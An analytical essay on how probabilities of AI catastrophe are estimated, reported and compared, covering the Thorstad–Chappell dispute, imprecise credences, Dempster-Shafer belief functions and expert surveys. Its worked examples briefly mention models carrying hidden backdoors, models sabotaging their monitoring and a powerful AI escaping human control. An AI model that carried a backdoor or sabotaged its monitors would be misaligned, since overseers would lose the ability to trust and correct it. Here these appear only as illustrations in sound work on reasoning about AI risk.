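| Probability of the high-stakes model | Its contribution | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000.99 |
| One in a million | 1 | About 2 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000000001 | About 1 |

The high-stakes model dominates only if its probability is well above one in a million, which is 1 divided by the stakes. Higher stakes would lower that threshold, so whether a probability is negligible depends on the stakes. Someone who says only that the high-stakes model is possible hasn't said which row of the table matches her view.

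Thorstad answered on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He thinks the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and nobody has offered enough evidence for it. In his view, some longtermists respond by assigning it a probability such as 1% without new evidence, and then pointing out that 1% is enough. He calls this the nontrivial probability gambit.

Thorstad's first complaint is that rival scenarios are too easy to name. Pascal's Wager recommends belief in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward. Critics reply that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad adds a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. The sensible response is to say that these scenarios are extremely improbable,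 rather than to invent a benevolent dictator to balance Carol, and that requires comparing how plausible different scenarios are.

He also argues that most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because so many of them exclude one another. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% each, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million each. Anyone can describe more than a million futures by varying the dictator's name and the year she takes power, so most of those descriptions must have a probability below one in a million.

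But this doesn't determine which scenarios get the low numbers. A broad claim covers many detailed futures, and how many it covers depends on how we divide them. In the comments on Thorstad's post, David Mathers compares the time of perils to the claim that there will be cars on Mars in 2120. He says the time of carols is more like the claim that there will be a humanoid crate-stacking robot nicknamed Carol there that year. He adds that people generally want to avoid extinction and can be expected to work to prevent it, whereas few will ever want compulsory carols.

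Thorstad's stronger point is that the versions of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates are quite specific. They combine four claims: the current risk is perhaps 10% to 20% per century, it falls within a few centuries, it falls by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it doesn't rise again for a million or even a billion years. If someone gives each claim a probability of 10%, given the ones before it, the combination has a probability of one in 10,000. To reach 10⁻¹⁵, she would have to give each claim about one in 5,600 on average, which is also a strong opinion and needs as much defence as 1% does.

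Finally, Thorstad objects to repeated use of the gambit. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation. If the argument also needs twelve other doubtful claims, each with a probability of 1% given the ones before it, the expected number of lives saved falls to 10,000. Just eight such claims bring the probability below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, the lowest threshold Thorstad mentions for theories that let us ignore tiny probabilities.

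This is right for claims that must all be true together. Chappell is considering a case where any one of several models would make the stakes high. If ten mutually exclusive models each have a probability of 1%, the probability that one of them is correct is 10%, and adding another model raises it. An argument about AI can contain both patterns. There may be many ways for a powerful AI to escape human control, but each of them requires someone to build it first.

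### What Chappell says he was arguing

In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that it misrepresented him. His 1% was an illustration for readers whose priors were close to his. He was attacking what he calls the best model fallacy, which is picking the most probable model and working out the stakes from that model alone. He thinks Thorstad's 2022 paper does this when it moves from the hypothesis being "probably false" to a conclusion about the value of preventing extinction. "Probably false" could mean a probability of 40% or one of 10⁻¹⁵. In the example above, the expected value would be about 400,000 at 40% and about 1 at 10⁻¹⁵.

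Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know how expected value works. He leaves out his own probabilities because the arguments in his papers don't establish any particular figure. That is a fair reason, but without a figure, readers can't tell whether the objections have lowered the probability enough to matter.

Chappell is mostly right about what his post argues. The original post has a footnote allowing people to assign vanishingly low credences where they think these are warranted, and he does so himself for Pascal's muggers, strangers who promise astronomical rewards in return for your wallet. But in one passage he writes that we should take the implications of a population model with very questionable assumptions seriously "so long as we can't rule out their assumptions". Here he uses the failure to rule something out in place of a probability, which is what Thorstad objects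 to.

Another objection, from a commenter called TFD, was that expected value is a sum over all outcomes, so one large positive term doesn't determine the total. A bell curve centred on zero has enormous positive values in its tail, but its average is still zero. In the example with two models, moving 1% of the probability from the low-stakes model to a third model with a value of −1,000,000 would reduce the expected value from 10,000.99 to 0.98. Chappell had made an exception for high stakes that cancel out, but checking whether they do requires comparing the probabilities of the good and bad scenarios, which is much of what Thorstad asked for.

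Thorstad and Chappell still disagree about who has to argue for a number. Thorstad holds that strong claims about the future should get a negligible probability until someone supports them. Chappell replies that people differ over which claims are strong. He takes Thorstad to be nearly certain that nobody will colonise other star systems within 2,000 years, and he finds that near-certainty implausible. He argues that a sceptic can't treat his own priors as correct by default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. This seems right as a reply to a sceptic who merely reports a low number, but it doesn't support 1%, since the sceptic doesn't have to treat Chappell's priors as correct by default either.

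One way to choose a number is to check what it implies about other questions. Toby Crisford tried this in the comments on Chappell's post. Suppose Ann gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10% and Bob gives it 10⁻²⁰. Bob sounds wildly overconfident. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century, assuming it has survived until then, Bob can say one in 1,000, while Ann seems committed to a much smaller number, which makes her sound overconfident.

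Crisford later withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk in the Nth century could fall in proportion to 1/N, which never looks absurdly low and still gives humanity an infinite expected future. Ann also has a simpler defence. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the probability of surviving 49 centuries is about one in 56,000. Surviving that long would be very strong evidence that the risk had fallen, and Ann's low number for the next century would reflect this evidence. Bob started so close to certainty that it would barely change his estimate.

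### When "5%" means "I can't rule it out"

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere (2023) was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because people may be more likely to discover and spread arguments for alarm than arguments against it. One commenter was suspicious of lower estimates too, and thought people were using 5% to mean "can't rule it out", because so many said 5% and so few said 0.1% or 0.001%.

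Survey answers give this suspicion some support. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 forecasting tournament, also covers a survey of 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower than the earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

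The lower answers aren't necessarily more sincere. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, but examples such as the one in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States may have pulled answers down. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled credence before they were asked, only a belief that extinction was possible and unlikely. Experts who have thought about the subject for years may be less easily swayed, but the follow-up did not test them.

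Some people can explain how they got their 5%. Another commenter under Sempere's post said they found the arguments of people with high estimates fairly persuasive, arrived at a middling probability, and then lowered it because of worries like Sempere's. This account gives readers specific steps to disagree with, unlike a bare "can't rule it out".

Asking for related probabilities can show whether a 5% is a stand-in for "it might happen." Someone who gives 5% for extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 is committed to no chance of extinction between 2030 and 2100. Someone who gives 5% to each of 30 mutually exclusive disasters, because she can't rule any of them out, has probabilities that add up to 150%, when they can't exceed 100%. If she revises her numbers when she sees this, the new ones are a better guide to what she thinks.

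A person may also report a small round number because she is honestly allowing for error. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two norms for reporting beliefs. A person can report what her own model of the situation implies, or she can first allow for gaps in the model. Suppose her model gives a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, she is 90% confident in the model, and she would say 20% if she had to abandon it. She would report 0.1% under the first norm and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%, under the second. Neither number is a mistake, but a listener who doesn't know which norm she is following could misjudge her opinion by a factor of about 20.

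Allowing for gaps in a model can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone's model implies an 80% chance of doom, but he is 60% confident in the model and would otherwise say 5%. His overall probability is then 50%.

Chappell cites a related point that Toby Ord and colleagues made in 2010. When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that the argument is flawed may matter more than the tiny probability it yields. Suppose the argument puts the probability at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of disaster would be one in 1,000 if it were. The total is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. A flaw only removes a reason for thinking the disaster so unlikely, and someone still has to supply the probability that applies without the argument. If she supplies 20% or one in 1,000 merely because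 she can't rule the disaster out, she is using the same stand-in at a later stage of the calculation.

### A 1% chance of superintelligence within five years

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gives a short argument for worrying about AI. Nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, so it is a matter of time. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and given reasonable uncertainty, we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. We also can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. He concludes that such a risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

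Most of these premises are about what we can't be confident of, and one contains a number. Chappell gives no probability that humanity fails to survive superintelligence, so readers have to supply their own. A person who is 90% confident of survival and a person who is 50% confident might both accept the premise about survival. If both put the chance of superintelligence in those five years at 1%, they would put the risk from its arrival at 0.1% and 0.5% respectively. Both could consider that risk high enough to support the conclusion.

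One commenter, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq, rejects the 1%. He argues that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the probability for each should start at much less than 1%, and he sees little evidence for raising it for this decade. He thinks language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning it. He also cites Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, could do. Nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century.

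Chappell answers that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of surprisingly fast progress, when a fair number of experts think it could be close. He finds it incredible to deny that the present would be among the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. This comes close to a derivation of his number, since the present period gets 1% if superintelligence will arrive in one of those 100 periods and each is equally likely. Those are large assumptions, but a critic can dispute them. He thinks Lovelace should have allowed for a small chance of rapid progress while expecting a 99% chance of a setback, and fergusq accepts that such a small chance was credible.

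The reply seems stronger than the objection. To keep the probability far below 1%, fergusq needs to be almost certain that present methods don't lead towards superintelligence, and progress since he wrote in January 2026 makes that certainty harder to defend. Mathers reaches a similar figure in a different way. He starts with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, divides it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and cuts this by a factor of five for the coming decade, which leaves 0.5%. He concedes that 25% may be much too high. His estimate is below Chappell's, but he still considers it worth worrying about, so he doesn't think it matters much whether the number is exactly 1%.

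Yarrow Bouchard objects that nobody could show such a number to be wrong. If the decade passes without superintelligence, people who gave it 0.002%, 2% or even 60% could all say that their estimate was reasonable. The objection is nearly right about the two lower numbers, since a decade without superintelligence would favour 0.002% over 2% by a ratio of only 1.02. It would favour 0.002% over 60% by a ratio of 2.5, which is modest evidence.

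Even if he granted the 1%, fergusq would reject the conclusion. He argues that AI safety already gets plenty of attention and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. This objection is about what research can achieve, so assigning a higher probability to superintelligence would not address it.

Vasco Grilo accepts that some research and precautions are worthwhile but denies that they are urgent, because he puts the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at 10⁻⁷. He says he knows of no evidence-based quantitative modelling that suggests otherwise, but the absence of such modelling is no more a reason for 10⁻⁷ than for 1%. To justify his figure, he would also need to argue either that superintelligence has less than a 1% chance of arriving in those ten years, or that humanity would have at least a 99.999% chance of surviving the rest of the period if it did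 arrive.

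## Reporting how much is unknown

Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses should have a credence of about 0.5 that the next toss lands heads. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin, and can't tell which side the bend favours, will probably also say 0.5. The first person has plenty of evidence and the second has none, but their numbers don't show this. Grilo's 10⁻⁷ for human extinction in the next ten years and Chappell's 1% for superintelligence within five years don't show how much evidence is behind them either.

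Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way, he wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that evidence can be balanced because it conflicts. If one witness says a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says it favours tails, 0.5 is a natural probability for heads, even though both witnesses think the coin is biased.

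A coin has two sides, so one half is a natural first guess at the probability of heads. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No number stands out for how confident you should be that the next object will also be toothpaste. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe seems more like this than like predicting a coin toss.

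### One number and how far it might move

One solution is to report a single credence and say how stable it would be under new evidence, which philosophers call its resilience. Suppose the person with the bent coin treats every possible bias as equally likely. One toss that lands heads raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and three heads in a row raise it to 4/5. If she had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head would raise it only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

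Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise credence and saying how much it might change. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 but who is very unsure shouldn't round it to "roughly 0.4", because that only throws away information. She could instead say "0.37, but an hour's thought might move it up or down by a factor of 2". For this to be consistent, she must think a fall to 0.185 is twice as likely as a rise to 0.74, so that her possible later credences average 0.37. If she thought them equally likely, her credence should already be about 0.46.

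Two people may both give an AI catastrophe a probability of 10%, but one's estimate may be much more resilient to new evidence than the other's. Suppose Maria arrives at 10% on every theory of AI that she takes seriously. Tom has a credence of 1/8 in a theory on which the probability is 80%, and 7/8 in one on which it is practically zero. An experiment then gives a result that is three times as likely on Tom's dangerous theory as on his safe one. His credence in the dangerous theory rises to 0.3, and his probability of catastrophe rises to 24%. Maria's stays at 10% because it doesn't depend on which of her theories is right. If Tom reported his credence in each theory and the probability of catastrophe on each, as well as the overall 10%, he would tell a laboratory which experiment is worth running.

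Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their models and evidence had improved. In Keynes's terms, the weight of their evidence had increased with little change in their probabilities.

Less than three months later, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August model forecasts, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that AI able to replace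 the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This doesn't prove that their August confidence was unreasonable, since unlikely things happen. But a statement about resilience is itself a forecast, and a reader who relied on this one would have been badly surprised.

Resilience also can't explain why many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on a bent one. If both credences are 0.5, both bets have the same expected payoff. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a clearer case. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite, so no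 single set of probabilities fits both choices.

These choices may be a mistake, or they may be a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet on an unknown mixture often knows something about it. Anyone who thinks they are reasonable needs a different way to represent belief.

### Imprecise credence

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities. For a coin known to be fair, the set contains only 0.5, and for the bent coin it might contain every number from 0 to 1. James Joyce compares such a set to a committee. Each member has exact credences and updates them by Bayes' rule, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If they all give a claim more than 0.5, she thinks it more likely than not. If they disagree about that, she has no opinion on it. Having an imprecise credence is different from having an exact one that is hard to put into words.

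Disagreement within her committee also differs from indifference. If she were indifferent between a bet on heads and a bet on tails, an extra cent on heads would make her prefer that bet, but it might not if her committee disagrees about the coin.

Imprecision can come from exact judgements. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that powerful AI will exist by some date, and 0.7 that governments will have failed to regulate it by then. If she has no idea how the two are related, her credence that both happen can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

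The philosopher Roger White used a coin to show that learning something can make a credence less precise. A friend chooses a claim you know nothing about and paints over both sides of a fair coin. She writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Then she tosses the coin, and the claim lands face up. The coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so anyone 90% sure of the claim should now be 90% sure of heads. Since the members of your committee have every credence from 0 to 1 in the claim, your credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to that whole range. This effect, called dilation, would also have occurred if the denial had landed face up. It would also happen if a laboratory picked at random between a model that always answers correctly and one that always answers incorrectly, then asked the chosen model a yes-or-no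 question that nobody had any idea how to answer.

White objects that if you know your credence will be imprecise whatever you see, it should be imprecise already. The usual reply is that each committee member updates properly. A member who is 90% sure of the claim moves to 0.9 if the claim lands face up and to 0.1 if the denial does, and these average 0.5. The committee ends up with the same range either way, but with different members at each end. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it is still odd that free information can leave you with no opinion where you had a firm one. The example also shows that the width of an interval doesn't measure missing evidence, since here the interval widened as evidence came in.

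A harder problem is that the committee can't learn if its members start with every credence from 0 to 1 in a hypothesis. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, multiply the odds by 59,049. A member who began at one in a billion rises only to about 6 in 100,000, and others began lower, so the range remains 0 to 1 however much evidence arrives. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A committee that began with credences from 0.01 to 0.99 would range from about 0.998 to almost exactly 1 after the same evidence.

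The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance learns nothing from evidence, and he recommended starting from a range slightly narrower than the full one. Others would remove any probability functions that had given the evidence an extremely low probability. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences, whereas Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers it a quite general problem. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma for people who adopted imprecise credences so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence, because the ways of escaping inertia seem to violate that requirement. The figures above show why. After the same evidence, the bottom of the range is 0.998 if it started at 0.01 and 0.00006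 if it started at one in a billion. Nobody had any evidence for choosing one starting point over the other, so the dispute about priors recurs as a dispute about the ends of the interval.

Elga argued in 2010 that credences should be precise because imprecise ones let people turn down a sure gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the bent coin, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both earns you $5 for certain. Anyone with a precise credence will want at least one of them, since the first has a positive expected value if her credence in heads is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. But for someone whose credence runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so she may refuse both.

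Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid this. Other philosophers found rules that do, and he acknowledged them in an erratum, though these rules give strange advice in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that even if no good rule existed, that would be a problem for decision-making, not for the description of belief. A person can lack an opinion even when having one would be convenient, but someone who has to act on an interval still needs a rule.

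### What kind of range is "35–65%"?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted "a 35-65% chance" that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This could be one imprecise credence that they all share, or a range of precise individual credences, from 35% for the least confident author to 65% for the most confident.

The range is more likely a list of individual forecasts, since the group usually gives separate forecasts for its members. In April, for example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The November post also calls Kokotajlo the most bullish of the authors. But its wording is "we also predict", so readers can easily take the range for a joint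 opinion. Tadepalli, who disagrees with the forecast, writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that "they put a 35-65% chance" on it.

The two readings imply different behaviour. Suppose someone lets the authors buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if such AI arrives before 2028. If they have precise credences spread between 35% and 65%, those above 50% should buy and those below should sell. If they all share one imprecise credence, they could all reasonably decline to do either. New evidence would also have different effects in the two cases. In the first, it could settle a disagreement between authors whose credences were already precise.

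The same post also gives a range of possible values for a speed, rather than for a probability. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends a third way to report ignorance. It comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, Belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and Plausibility is the total weight minus the weight of evidence against the claim.

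In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and each of the three unseen sides could be either. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

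Your Belief that the roll shows no star is 2/6. The two Beliefs add up to 1/2, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its denial always add up to 1. The missing half belongs to the unseen sides, which support neither claim.

Evidence about a witness works the same way. If Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, you have a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt. You have a Belief of 0 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right man. His guilt therefore has a Plausibility of 1.

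For AI risk, Lohn writes the three weights as a triplet that adds up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who says "20%" might mean [0.2, 0.8, 0], which assigns no weight to ignorance, or [0.2, 0, 0.8], which contains no evidence against catastrophe. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable can multiply both certainties by 0.3 and move the rest to ignorance, which changes the first of these triplets to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

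### From a triplet back to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C/(C + N), which ignores I. For the die this gives 1/3. He considers a study in which people concerned about AI gave a probability of 0.25 for AI-caused extinction by 2100. By his formula, that could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with a Plausibility of 0.25. It could equally mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where there is hardly any evidence either way and the Plausibility is 0.997. He is right that "25%" doesn't distinguish these cases, and a policymaker would need to know which one applies because they are very different.

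But someone who knows only 0.4% of what she needs to know has little reason to choose 25% as her probability of catastrophe. If she divides her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, she gets 0.1% + 49.8% = 49.9%. If she thinks catastrophes of this kind are rare and assigns 1% of her ignorance to catastrophe, she gets about 1.1%.

| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally | 1% of ignorance to catastrophe |
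|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.067 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.011 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 | 0.258 |

Each rule assumes something about what nobody has seen. Lohn's rule assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. That is sensible for a die if you saw three sides at random, but bold for AI, where most of the evidence comes from existing models and most of the ignorance is about future ones. An equal split assumes that catastrophe and survival are equally likely wherever evidence is lacking. Strangely, this means that distrusting an expert who says 20% raises the probability to 41%.

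Lohn's formula does worse in the last row of the table. It assigns catastrophe a probability of 1 when an expert is 25% certain of it, has no evidence against it and has a great deal of ignorance. It would do the same for an expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999]. It would also make Colonel Mustard certainly guilty on the word of one fallible witness, although Lohn writes that Mustard's guilt is more than 80% probable and that "there is no basis for determining how much higher".

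He justifies the formula in a footnote by treating ignorance as a uniform prior of 0.5. That works if C and N are the probabilities of the evidence given catastrophe and given no catastrophe. Evidence three times as likely without a catastrophe would lower an even prior to 0.25. But in the triplet they are shares of certainty, and 0.001 and 0.003 are tiny shares. Dempster's rule, which the brief uses to combine independent sources, multiplies the even prior by the Plausibilities, 0.997 for catastrophe and 0.999 for no catastrophe, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.4995 rather than 0.25.

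The choice of formula also affects what Lohn concludes about disagreement. The sceptics in the study gave catastrophe a probability of 0.001, and the concerned group gave it 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much is unknown. If the unknown share is instead split equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same triplets give probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.5, and the concerned group's probability is only about twice the sceptics'. Lohn doesn't think the groups had equal Beliefs. The concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping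 changes tend to be slow.

### The replies from probability theory

A Bayesian can reply that a single number is only a summary, and that a probability distribution over hypotheses already expresses ignorance. For the die, the hypotheses are that the unseen sides have 0, 1, 2 or 3 stars, which would make the chance of rolling a star 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The lowest and highest of these are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, and the distribution also gives the probability of each hypothesis. If all four are equally likely, the overall probability of a star is 5/12.

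Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that evidence rarely justifies. He has a point. With the three models that might sabotage their monitoring, for example, you could give equal weight to each possible number of sabotaging models or to each combination of them. But his conversion formula also depends on a choice of this kind, and a distribution at least makes the choice visible to critics.

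Someone who reports only the average of her distribution can mislead people. Suppose she spreads her credence over hypotheses that put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from one in ten billion to 1, and gives each power of ten the same weight. Half her credence is on probabilities below one in 100,000, but her overall probability is about 4.3%, and almost all of that comes from the hypotheses above 1%. Listeners could not infer this distribution from the 4.3% alone.

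The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a more basic criticism of Dempster-Shafer theory. He interpreted Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be far lower than the probability that the claim is true. A Belief of 0.001 in catastrophe therefore doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely. In a 1990 paper, he also argued that the theory handles if-then knowledge badly and that its updating method can produce beliefs unfit to guide decisions.

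The three prisoners puzzle shows what can go wrong with updating. In an AI version, someone picks one of three models, A, B and C, at random and gives it a hidden backdoor. Your Belief that it is A is 1/3. An auditor who knows which model was picked agrees to name a clean model other than A. She has to name C if the backdoor is in B, and B if it is in C. If it is in A, she can name either, and you don't know how she would choose.

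If she names B, Dempster's rule removes the weight on B, keeps all the weight on A and C, and rescales, so your Belief in A rises to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if she had named C, so you could have predicted the rise before she spoke. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A stays at 1/3 if she was equally likely to name either clean model. If you allow for every way she might choose, your credence widens from exactly 1/3 to the range from 0 to 1/2, which is another case of dilation.

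Pearl nevertheless thought that belief functions, as Lohn quotes him, "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Lohn's practical advice relies on little more than this descriptive use. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, against one. He concedes that these answers may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice giving them. But an expert who says "25%, with very little evidence either way" tells a policymaker more than one who says only "25%", and nobody has to convert the remark about evidence into another number.

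## Reading and combining other people's estimates

Estimates of AI risk often change as people repeat them. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, at more than 10%. A week later, Shendruk attacked the figure in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), but gave the deadline as 2030, six years too early. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he gave Axios that figure for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

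Anyone comparing or combining estimates therefore has to go back to the original question and check what event it was about and by what date. They also have to check whether the person meant how likely the event is, how certain she is of it, or only that it could happen.

### What the surveys asked

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave four groups of experts a short questionnaire about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks would come with it. The respondents expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years later (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

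In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was how probable it is that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave large numbers. The question set no date. It also included futures in which everyone survives but nobody has any power, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

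AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by pointing out that four wordings of the question produced similar answers, with a median of 10% for one and 5% for the other three. That is good evidence that the typical respondent sees a real danger, but weaker evidence for the number. One wording asked only about the next 100 years, and people should give a lower figure for a century than for all time unless they expect nearly all the danger to come within that century. Some respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

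The sample may also lean towards worried researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among about 20,000 researchers invited. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the doomers' point of view. About 14% of those invited took part. If others declined for the same reason, the true median is lower, but nobody knows how many did.

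Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are not representative of other groups.

Other surveys don't ask for a probability. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports on a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not very concerned. That needn't contradict AI Impacts, since a person can give extinction a probability of 5% and still worry more about disinformation. Wanting to slow AI down doesn't reveal a credence either. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or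 stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could want this because she thinks catastrophe is likely, because she thinks even a 1% chance of it is far too high, or because she fears for people's jobs.

### The current panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with very accurate records in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, it considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

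The table gives the experts' median answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. "Slow" means AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The last row shows the answers four AI models gave to a similar question in September.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
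| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Hubinger's estimate does conflict with these. Extinction by 2036 would also be a catastrophe of this kind by 2050, so his estimate implies a probability above 10%, while the median expert gives 2%. Amodei's figure can't be compared this way, because things could go really badly without killing a tenth of humanity.

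The four AI models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. It is doubtful that these answers express credences. Even if they do, the models learned from many of the same human writings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who reached their estimates independently.

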